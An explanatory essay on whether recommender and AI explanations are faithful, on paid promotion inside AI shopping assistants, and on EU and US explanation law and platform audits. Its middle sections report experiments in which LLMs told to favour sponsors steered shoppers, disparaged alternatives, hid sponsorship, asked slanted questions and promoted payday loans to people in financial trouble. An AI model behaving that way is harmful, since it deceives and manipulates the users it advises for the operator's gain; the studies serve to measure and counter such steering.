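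In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain their judgements by proposing changes that would reverse them. For instance, a model first judged whether a film review was positive. It then edited the review as little as possible, trying to reverse its judgement, and judged the edited version. The edit counted as faithful if the judgement flipped. Among ten open models, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

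When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits matched the evidence that people had marked more closely, but flipped the models' judgements less often. The explanations had become more plausible but less faithful. The study tested fairly small models on simple classification tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a shopping assistant. Still, making an assistant's explanations look more like human reasoning could make them less faithful.

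An easier test compares the explanation with known facts. The tester splits the explanation into separate claims, checks each one against the product data or the customer's records, and calculates the share that are confirmed. If an explanation of a tent recommendation has five claims and the data confirm four, it scores 80%. The fifth claim might be false, or it might be one the data can't confirm or refute, such as "perfect for family trips". This test catches false statements about items and users, but not invented reasons or omissions. For example, "Because you like hiking" would score 100% if the customer's records show an interest in hiking, even if that interest played no part in the recommendation.

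Researchers can also test a method on a model whose reasons they already know. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using particular weights for different attributes, then asked the models how much weight they gave to each. The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, and training on examples of accurate reports raised these figures. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the real ones. That is far better than guessing, but a recommender whose reports were this accurate could still greatly understate the weight it gives to profit margin.

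Because the researchers set the weights, this test can reveal omitted reasons as well as invented ones. But an explanation method that passes on a model with planted preferences may still fail on a commercial recommender with millions of learned weights. A shop could run a more relevant test by adding a margin bonus to a copy of its own recommender and checking whether the explanations change. If the bonus puts a different tent first and the explanations stay the same, they can't be giving the real reason for the ranking.

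### When a justification is enough

Some researchers argue that an explanation of a recommendation doesn't need to describe how the software produced it. A customer wants to know whether a tent will suit her family, and a true statement about its size, weight and performance in rain answers that question however the software chose the tent. Similarly, a shop assistant may recommend the first tent that comes to mind and still give good reasons for buying it. An accurate account of the recommender's calculations might help the customer much less.

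Herrewijnen and colleagues offer a version of this defence when they propose that LLMs should give people arguments to weigh. They value an explanation for bringing out assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives rather than for revealing how the model reached its answer. But in their view, an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", so explanations must be faithful as well as useful.

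That limit seems too strict for a tent. If the shop correctly states that the tent sleeps four and weighs 9 kg, a customer can safely act on those facts even if the recommender ignored both. The defence works when the claims are true, the customer can check them, the shop lists drawbacks alongside benefits, and she is deciding only whether the item is good enough. It works better if the shop also shows A and B side by side, with the same kinds of facts about each, because she can then choose A for herself whatever the shop's margin on B.

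The defence fails when people use the explanation to learn about the system. A customer who wants to stop getting hiking recommendations needs to know which of her purchases caused them. A court considering a bail model needs to know whether the model uses race, which a list of sensible reasons for detaining a particular defendant would not show. The students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment had to decide whether to deploy a model, so a merely plausible justification would mislead them.

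An accurate description of a product can also mislead customers when the order of the recommendations carries information. A customer who sees tent B in first place may reasonably assume that the shop expects it to suit her best. A true description of B does not correct that assumption, and "Because you like hiking" strengthens it. Changing the message to "Good for hiking" would avoid a claim about why the shop chose the tent, but customers may still read it as the reason because it appears beside a recommendation. They would also still not know that a more suitable tent came second.

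## Paid promotion inside AI shopping advice

A search engine that sells advertising usually gives the ads their own slots, so a shopper can scroll past them. An AI shopping assistant can mix promotion into its advice. When a shopper wants a tent, the same LLM answers questions, picks which tents to mention and writes the reasons for buying them. If the company earns more from one tent, it can bias all three steps toward that tent. A hidden bonus for profit margin in a ranking algorithm changes only the order of the tents, but an LLM can also change what the shopper reads about each one.

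Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define this influence as a difference between two probabilities:

commercial influence = chance of the item being recommended or chosen with the promotion − chance without it

If 20% of customers would choose a tent without the promotion and 50% choose it with it, the promotion's influence is 30 percentage points. A customer sees only one version of the answer, so she can't work out this influence. It may even help her if the tent suits her and she would otherwise have missed it.

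Qiu and Mei argue that paid promotion is easiest to disclose when it is a named product, and much harder when a payment changes the emphasis of a whole answer, leads the user towards a particular next step or gradually shapes the user's tastes.

### Where the ads appear and what companies promise

OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the ad business reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in August. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

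OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that ads are always labeled. Users can avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. In October, the company announced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, and repeated its promise that ads do not influence answers. It also says it keeps ads out of sensitive conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

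Other companies have made different choices. The table follows the official documents that Qiu and Mei collected in May 2026.

| Assistant | Paid promotion | What the company says |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan | Ads are labelled, separate from the answer and have no influence on it |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | The whole conversation helps select the ad, and an "ad voice" explains the connection |
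| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and, in some countries, within the AI-written overview | Ads come from Google's existing campaigns and auctions |
| Meta AI | None disclosed inside chats | Chats may help personalize ads on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | None, though users can buy products there | Advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | Advertisers will not influence answers, and there will be no unsolicited product placements |

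Copilot's "ad voice" is an explanation. It could accurately describe how an ad relates to the conversation and still leave out the advertiser's budget, which also helps determine which ads appear.

OpenAI's promise is consistent with what it has disclosed about its software. One system writes the answer and a separate one finds the ad, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, and an LLM interprets the chat and suggests ads that might fit. The ads then compete in an auction based on bids and relevance. This design lets ChatGPT answer without waiting for an ad, but it can't prove that commercial goals never affect the answers. Outsiders would need access to the model's instructions and training to check that.

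The boundary between ads and advice is also shifting. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, describes a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with a business-sponsored agent and ask it questions.

### An experiment with assistants told to persuade

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how far an assistant can steer shoppers when it tries. They ran two experiments in January and February 2026, after registering their predictions. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the United States, browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books and each chose one to receive.

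The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average. About 20% of people would have picked one by chance.

Each participant used one of five versions of the shop, with about 400 people per version. One version was an ordinary search page. In the other four, participants chatted with an LLM chosen at random from two Chinese models (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2) and three American ones (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro).

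| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

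The second and third versions had the same interface, so the rise from 26.8% to 61.2% came from what the model wrote. Chatting instead of searching made little difference by itself, since the 4.4-point gap between the first two versions could be due to chance. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people.

Salvi and colleagues also found that, in the third version, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. They were far more likely to contain superlatives (a gap of 96 percentage points) and to link the book to the reader's tastes (65 points). Outright false claims were rare, but descriptions of the other books were much more likely to include caveats (55 points) or to be flat (42 points).

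People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model disparaged the alternatives in these ways. Personalized reasons were also associated with more sponsored choices, but less strongly. These associations don't establish that the wording caused the choices, because the models adapted their wording to each conversation and some people may have been easier to persuade from the start.

This may help explain why the labels had so little effect. A "Sponsored" label marks the promoted book, but much of the persuasion seems to have come from discouraging descriptions of the unlabeled books. Some models also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

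Labels may have reduced sponsored choices, even though the 5.7-point drop was not statistically significant. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The comparison is also a little less reliable because the versions with and without labels came from separate experiments a few weeks apart. Even a 12-point drop would have left sponsored choices far above the 26.8% for neutral descriptions.

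### Whether shoppers noticed, and whether they minded

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. When the model persuaded openly but without labels, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, and about 80% of the books those participants named were sponsored. Multiplying the two figures gives the average score of 17.9%. The score was low mainly because most participants didn't suspect anything, since those who did could usually tell which books the model was promoting.

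Even with labels and a warning, the score reached only 35.1%. Some of these participants may have seen the labels without considering the chatbot's advice biased. When the model hid its intent, it used less personalization and treated the other books more evenly. This made it somewhat less influential, but people still chose sponsored books about one and a half times as often as with neutral descriptions.

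To measure how much people valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues let them keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between the five versions. The researchers conclude that the models had genuinely convinced people.

The evidence for that is weak. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to one of the books, which had an average price of $7.40, so they can't have cared much about the books. The sponsored books were also a random selection, so people had no particular reason to value them less. A shop that promoted overpriced or unsuitable products might get a different result.

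The researchers then told people the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions, by 3.2 points in the neutral chat, and by a non-significant 1.2 points on the search page. Only about a third of people had kept their book initially, so a 5-point drop is roughly one in seven of them, though Salvi and colleagues call these changes modest.

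The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels throughout, so the labels evidently left out something that mattered to them. They may have known which books were sponsored but not that the chatbot was trying to persuade them to choose one.

The researchers told the models to persuade, so the experiment shows what an assistant can do rather than how ChatGPT or Copilot behaves. ChatGPT's ads, as OpenAI describes them, are more like the two versions that changed only a book's position, though neither version had a labelled ad below an independent answer. Sponsored Agents may be closer to the version with labels, since users know that a business is behind the conversation.

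People may also be harder to persuade when they spend their own money on something more expensive than an e-book, or when they have used an assistant for months. But real advertisers can target people likely to want their products, which random sponsorship did not do.

### How models respond to a mild instruction

A company could influence its assistant without ordering it to persuade anyone. Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Ads in AI Chatbots?*, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. They asked the models to give priority to certain airlines that paid the site a commission, but left them room to decline. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

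Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

In a second test, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored airline and only wanted to book. Every model still sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about price, duration or stops, but many answers misled in other ways. When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price 21% of the time.

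Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but it hid the sponsorship in at least 95% of the cases where it mentioned the sponsored flight. A company that tested only for biased descriptions would have missed the hidden sponsorship.

When told to consider only the customer's interests, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

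To separate the customer's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues fitted this formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × (commission rate × sponsored price)

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, where zero means 50%. α is the model's overall tendency to favor the sponsored flight, β its sensitivity to the customer's loss, and γ its sensitivity to the company's gain.

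Suppose the sponsored flight costs $1,350 and the other one $600. The extra $750 is one and a half times the wealth of someone with $500, but less than 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. The company earns $13.50 from a 1% commission and $270 from a 20% commission. Most models responded to the customer's loss, but they responded less consistently to the company's gain.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, found the same pattern when they repeated this test on an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed them by only a few points. The instruction to favour sponsors seems to have mattered more than the size of the commission.

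### A request that removes most of the effect

Maier and colleagues repeated the main experiments on twelve models, ten of them open models that Wu and colleagues had mostly not tested. They also added a short request to the customer's message to test whether users could protect themselves this way. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the customer added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
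| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request worked best, but the table may have contributed little. The request also included an instruction to choose by price, and that instruction worked almost as well without the table. To isolate the table's effect, the researchers would have needed to test a request for a table with no instruction on how to choose.

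Protecting a tent buyer this way would be harder, because the cheapest tent may leak. She would have to say what makes a tent acceptable and trust the model to fill in the table correctly. Still, a table gives the same facts about each product, which makes it harder to praise one tent at length and dismiss the others in a sentence.

The models in this study were less biased than those Wu and colleagues tested. Only three of the twelve recommended the sponsored flight in more than half of trials. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which LLM classified the answers. When three LLMs classified the same 1,000 replies from the open models, the resulting rates were 47%, 65% and 71%. The result for the table request is much more certain, since the rate was below 2% with all three classifiers.

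Maier and colleagues tested the request only on flights, so nobody has shown that it protects people from harmful products. In another experiment, a user in financial trouble asked for advice from an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. The two OpenAI models promoted these loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

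The researchers counted any answer that mentioned such a lender or loan as promotion, so they may have included some warnings. They checked 30 replies and estimated an error rate below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a rate that low. Wu and colleagues also found that every model they tested on these loans recommended them in at least 60% of trials, except Claude Opus 4.5, which did so in no more than 1%. This exception shows that a model can decline to promote a harmful product even when its instructions encourage promotion.

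Maier and colleagues argue that someone in financial distress can't compare offers, so advice about writing better prompts won't help much. They see the developer's safety training as the only remaining protection.

### Influence through the questions an assistant asks

An assistant can also favour a sponsor before it recommends anything, by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated shoppers. In one example, headphones A cost 103 and score 9 out of 10 on a first feature, which could be sound quality, and 4 on comfort. Headphones B cost 114 and score 4 on the first feature and 10 on comfort. Both score 6 on battery life.

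If B is the sponsored product, the assistant can ask, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A shopper who cares mostly about sound, a little about comfort and least about battery life will truthfully answer "comfort". A separate recommender that has no information about the sponsorship then picks B because it is more comfortable. On Li's scale of how well a product suits the shopper, B scores 0.525 and A scores 0.760.

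The explanation "We chose these because you care more about comfort than battery life" would be faithful to what the recommender did and true of the shopper. The bias is in the question, so a test that removes factors from the recommender would not detect it.

Li tested three kinds of question on 40 cases with other products, including tents. Neutral questions led to the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the model that the platform would benefit from one product, but that it should stay helpful, left the figure at 40%. Telling it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's raised the figure to 70%. Compared with neutral questions, these targeted questions led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better one in none.

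An LLM judge rated every recommendation in 20 of the targeted conversations as consistent with the shopper's answer, although five were clearly worse than the best option. When the judge checked whether the assistant's question covered the important trade-off, it flagged all 20 conversations. An auditor therefore needs to examine the whole conversation, including what the assistant didn't ask.

The mild instruction had no effect here, but a mild instruction biased many of the models that recommended flights. Li's test used a different task and a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, for the questions, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The cases also came from one simple template and involved no real shoppers. The results show that biased questions can work, but they are not evidence that any shop uses them.

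### Whether disclosure lowers trust

People may trust an assistant less if they learn that it carries advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which an advertising disclosure on a product that users had asked for lowered trust in the AI by making it seem less neutral. It also cites a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% of whom said that ads would make them less willing to use personalization.

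Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean less influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tended to flatter and agree with its users. A label that only identified it as AI had no clear effect. Labels that warned about the flattery lowered trust in the AI's moral character by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, but did little to stop its advice from swaying people. This resembles what Salvi and colleagues found with their labels, though the study tested flattery rather than sponsorship.

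Pointing out the manipulation itself may have a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people took advice from an AI agent with a hidden incentive. Those whose interface exposed the agent's manipulative tactics trusted its good intentions 0.84 standard deviations less than those without the interface. They still rated its advice lower after both groups had learned about the incentive. For a shopping assistant, the equivalent might be a note that it has written three times as much about the sponsored tent as about the others.

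General trust in AI fell in both groups by the end of that experiment, so one manipulative assistant may damage the reputation of others. More immediately, a company that discloses its promotions may be trusted less than a competitor that hides them, and hidden persuasion still worked well in the e-book experiment. Legal duties to disclose can reduce that disadvantage if they are enforced and cover both companies.

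## What the law requires platforms to explain

Depending on the situation, EU law can require a company to describe how it ranks things in general, tell people why they saw a particular advertisement, or explain a decision about them. A shopper who gets a tent suggestion is mostly entitled to the general description, while someone whose loan application is rejected may be entitled to an explanation of that decision.

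### How a platform ranks things in general

Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to online platforms, services that store their users' material and show it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. Small companies are exempt, and a shop that sells only its own goods usually doesn't meet the definition.

A platform that uses a recommender must set out the recommender's "main parameters" in plain language in its terms and conditions. It must give at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, along with any options users have for changing the parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them from the part of the site where the ranking appears. Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer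 a version of each recommender that works without profiling (automatically evaluating people from their personal data).

In EU consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, covers sites where shoppers can search for products from different sellers. These sites must describe the main ranking parameters and their relative importance in a section that shoppers can easily reach from the results. The directive also bans search results that don't clearly disclose advertisements or payments for a higher position, including indirect payments such as a higher commission on each sale.

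These rules apply to searches. The directive defines a query as a keyword, phrase "or other input", so a request typed to an AI shopping assistant would probably count, but an unprompted suggestion on a home page probably would not. A shop that favours its own high-margin tent also has no payment to disclose, because nobody paid it for the placement.

None of these provisions requires platforms to show a reason beside each suggestion, let alone a faithful one. In the earlier example of two hiking tents, a bonus for profit margin put tent B ahead of tent A, although relevance contributed far more to both scores. A platform could truthfully call relevance its most significant criterion without telling the shopper that profit margin put B first.

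The law does limit what a shop can say if it chooses to give a reason. The same directive bans deceptive information that is likely to change a purchase decision, including information about the seller's motives. The ban covers even factually correct statements if their overall presentation deceives. "We chose this tent because it suits you best" could therefore be unlawful if the shop ranked its tents by profit margin. "Because you like hiking" would be harder to challenge. A regulator would have to examine the ranking to check either claim.

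### Why someone saw an advertisement

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act sets more specific rules for advertisements. A platform must make clear to each person, for each advertisement, that it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it is shown and who paid for it. The platform must also give "meaningful information" about the main parameters it used to select that person and, where possible, how to change them. This information must be easy to reach from the advertisement itself.

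This duty comes close to requiring a faithful explanation of a single case, since a parameter that nobody used can't be one of the main ones. But the platform can leave out any parameter that isn't a "main" one, and the duty covers only paid promotion. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues note in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) that it doesn't cover hidden influencer marketing. An AI assistant that answers one person in private doesn't clearly fit the definition of an online platform, so its users may have to rely on consumer law.

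### Why a decision went against someone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people stronger rights over decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under Article 15, they can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disputed for years whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions an explanation only in its non-binding introductory recitals.

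The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

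An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value she scored on each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice instead ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a form she can understand. The company must do this even if its system is complex, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

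The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. It also ruled that a company wanting to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible account of some other calculation would not be enough. If checking the account would expose trade secrets or other people's data, the woman has to rely on a regulator or judge to do it.

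The right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. But the court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the borrower may still have no right under the GDPR to an explanation of the score.

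If a company bases a decision about a borrower on the output of a high-risk AI system, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets her ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies even if a person has the final say, but only if no other EU law already provides it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not product recommendations.

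It is less clear whether she can use Article 86 yet. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirements for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only parts of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

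Article 86 may not help any borrower as of December 2026. The rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. Another article exempts high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III applies, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, that exempts every bank's current credit-scoring system. The article that sets the dates does not mention Article 86, so courts may have to decide how the provisions apply together.

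### What US lenders must say

American borrowers have a narrower right that is easier to use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, either in its notice or on request. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or a qualifying score. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

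Under the regulation's official interpretation, lenders generally need not give more than four reasons, but these must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The rule therefore puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. In the interpretation's example, if the age of an applicant's car was a main reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

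The interpretation also describes an acceptable way of finding the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest behind. Suppose a lender requires 600 points and an applicant gets 560:

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
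| Card balances | 90 | 140 | −50 |
| Length of credit history | 110 | 130 | −20 |
| Payment record | 160 | 155 | +5 |
| Income | 200 | 180 | +20 |
| Total | 560 | 605 | −45 |

In an American notice, the lender would report that her card balances were too high and her credit history too short. The kind of answer the EU's Court of Justice has suggested would instead tell her what would have changed the outcome. Bringing her card balances to the average would raise her score to 610, enough for the loan, while a longer credit history alone would only bring it to 580.

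### One tent and one loan

| Situation | What the company must tell her | Does it cover her own case? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large EU marketplace suggests a tent | The main ranking criteria, in its terms and conditions | No |
| The same marketplace shows her an advertisement for a tent | Who is behind it, and the main parameters used to target her | Yes, but only the targeting |
| An EU lender's software refuses her a loan | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, if she asks | Yes |
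| A US lender refuses her a loan | The principal reasons | Yes |

On a marketplace this large, the shopper can also switch to recommendations that don't use profiling. Under the GDPR, she can ask for a copy of her personal data, which might include the sleeping bags she bought as a wedding present, but she would have to guess whether that purchase led to the tent suggestion. The law doesn't entitle her to an explanation of the logic because a tent suggestion rarely affects anyone as much as a refused loan.

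Giving people a right to an explanation only when they individually lose enough makes sense for a single suggestion, which a customer can ignore. It makes less sense for a marketplace that steers millions of small purchases towards the products it earns most from, because no single customer loses enough to qualify.

### Audits of the explanations that platforms give

Platforms were explaining advertisements before the Digital Services Act required it, and researchers soon found faults in the explanations. In 2018, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button (*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*). They collected 26,173 advertisements and their explanations from 35 users. They also bought advertisements aimed at these users so they could compare the actual targeting with Facebook's explanations.

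Facebook's ad explanations never named more than one of the attributes that Andreou and colleagues had targeted. Which one appeared depended on the type of attribute and how common it was. They warned that an advertiser targeting people by a rare and sensitive attribute could exploit this by adding a very common one, which might be the only one users saw. Some explanations also suggested that the advertiser "may" have chosen attributes it had never selected. Omitted and invented reasons also occur in explanations of product recommendations.

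A separate Facebook page listed what the company had inferred about each user but left out information from data brokers. The researchers counted 1,121 attributes that advertisers could use to target Americans, 507 of which came from brokers.

TikTok's explanations of recommended videos did no better in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, an audit by Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024). The researchers used automated accounts, so they knew everything each account had done. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented on anything. Other reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, were so general that they appeared in every explanation.

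Audits like these go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies of the platform's recommendations and found that their results were hard to reproduce and held only for a short time. Solarova and colleagues report that some of the explanatory features in the TikTok study had disappeared by 2026.

Controls have problems too. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, found that marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective way to get TikTok to stop showing a topic, but the option was hard to find. Once accounts stopped using the option, the unwanted topic often took over their feeds again.

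The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits every year. Solarova and colleagues read four reports from the first round, published in late 2024, to see how auditors had checked several duties, including the duty to let users change how a recommender works:

- **YouTube.** The auditors said they had compared recommendations before and after changing the options and found that the options had an effect. They did not say how large it was.
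- **Facebook and Instagram.** The auditors checked that the options existed and were easy to reach. The two reports were nearly identical.
- **TikTok.** The auditors said they could not get enough evidence to tell whether the options had worked throughout the period.

Across the duties that Solarova and colleagues examined, TikTok's auditors reached negative conclusions where they admitted the limits of their evidence, while the other platforms' auditors reached positive ones on evidence that was often no stronger. This gives auditors a reason not to look too closely, especially as the platforms pay them. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may contain better tests.

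### Enforcement in 2025

Regulators and courts have begun to enforce the Act's transparency rules. In June 2025 the European Commission accepted binding commitments from the marketplace AliExpress, including some on the transparency of its advertising and recommendations. In October an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop resetting Facebook and Instagram users' choice of a feed that isn't based on profiling. In December the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for faults in its public archive of advertisements.

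These cases concerned whether platforms had provided working disclosures and controls. None of them depended on whether the reason a platform gave an individual user was true, which the researchers tested in their audits of Facebook and TikTok.

### Whether the duties help

BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues for a right to explanation in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) because people who don't know why a decision went against them can't challenge it if it is unfair or mistaken. The Dun & Bradstreet case supports this argument, since the mismatch between the woman's apparently good score and the refusal came to light because she demanded an explanation and went to court when the answer made no sense.

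Published explanations also give outsiders something to test. Mousavi and colleagues could not have shown that TikTok's reasons were false if TikTok had not given any. Verfassungsblog (2023) described Article 27 as some progress because platforms had published few details about how their recommendations work.

Critics doubt that disclosure solves the underlying problems. In *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, Budzinski and Karg (2022) worried that recommenders could distort competition and favour some viewpoints, and found the Act's reliance on transparency inadequate. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an automated decision usually want something done about it rather than an explanation. They thought outside audits could achieve more.

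Another objection is that few people will read the notices. Many of Tran and colleagues' participants didn't open an explanation that was one click away, and a ranking description in the terms and conditions is much harder to find. For people who do read the description, a list of sensible criteria may be reassuring even though it gives no information about the product in front of them. Sponsorship labels are much more visible, but they did little to protect shoppers in the e-book experiment.

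The objection is strongest against general descriptions of ranking. A refused borrower has a reason to read an explanation and can act on it, but a shopper has little reason to read about ranking criteria. These descriptions are therefore mainly useful to regulators, researchers and competing sellers. They can still protect shoppers who don't read them, but only if someone compares them with what the system does, and the first official audits did little of that.

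Shoppers would benefit more if platforms had to disclose when a payment or profit margin changed which product came first. A platform could determine this by ranking the products again without those factors. It would not have to publish its margins, and a regulator could check the result in confidence, much as the Court of Justice allows for trade secrets.
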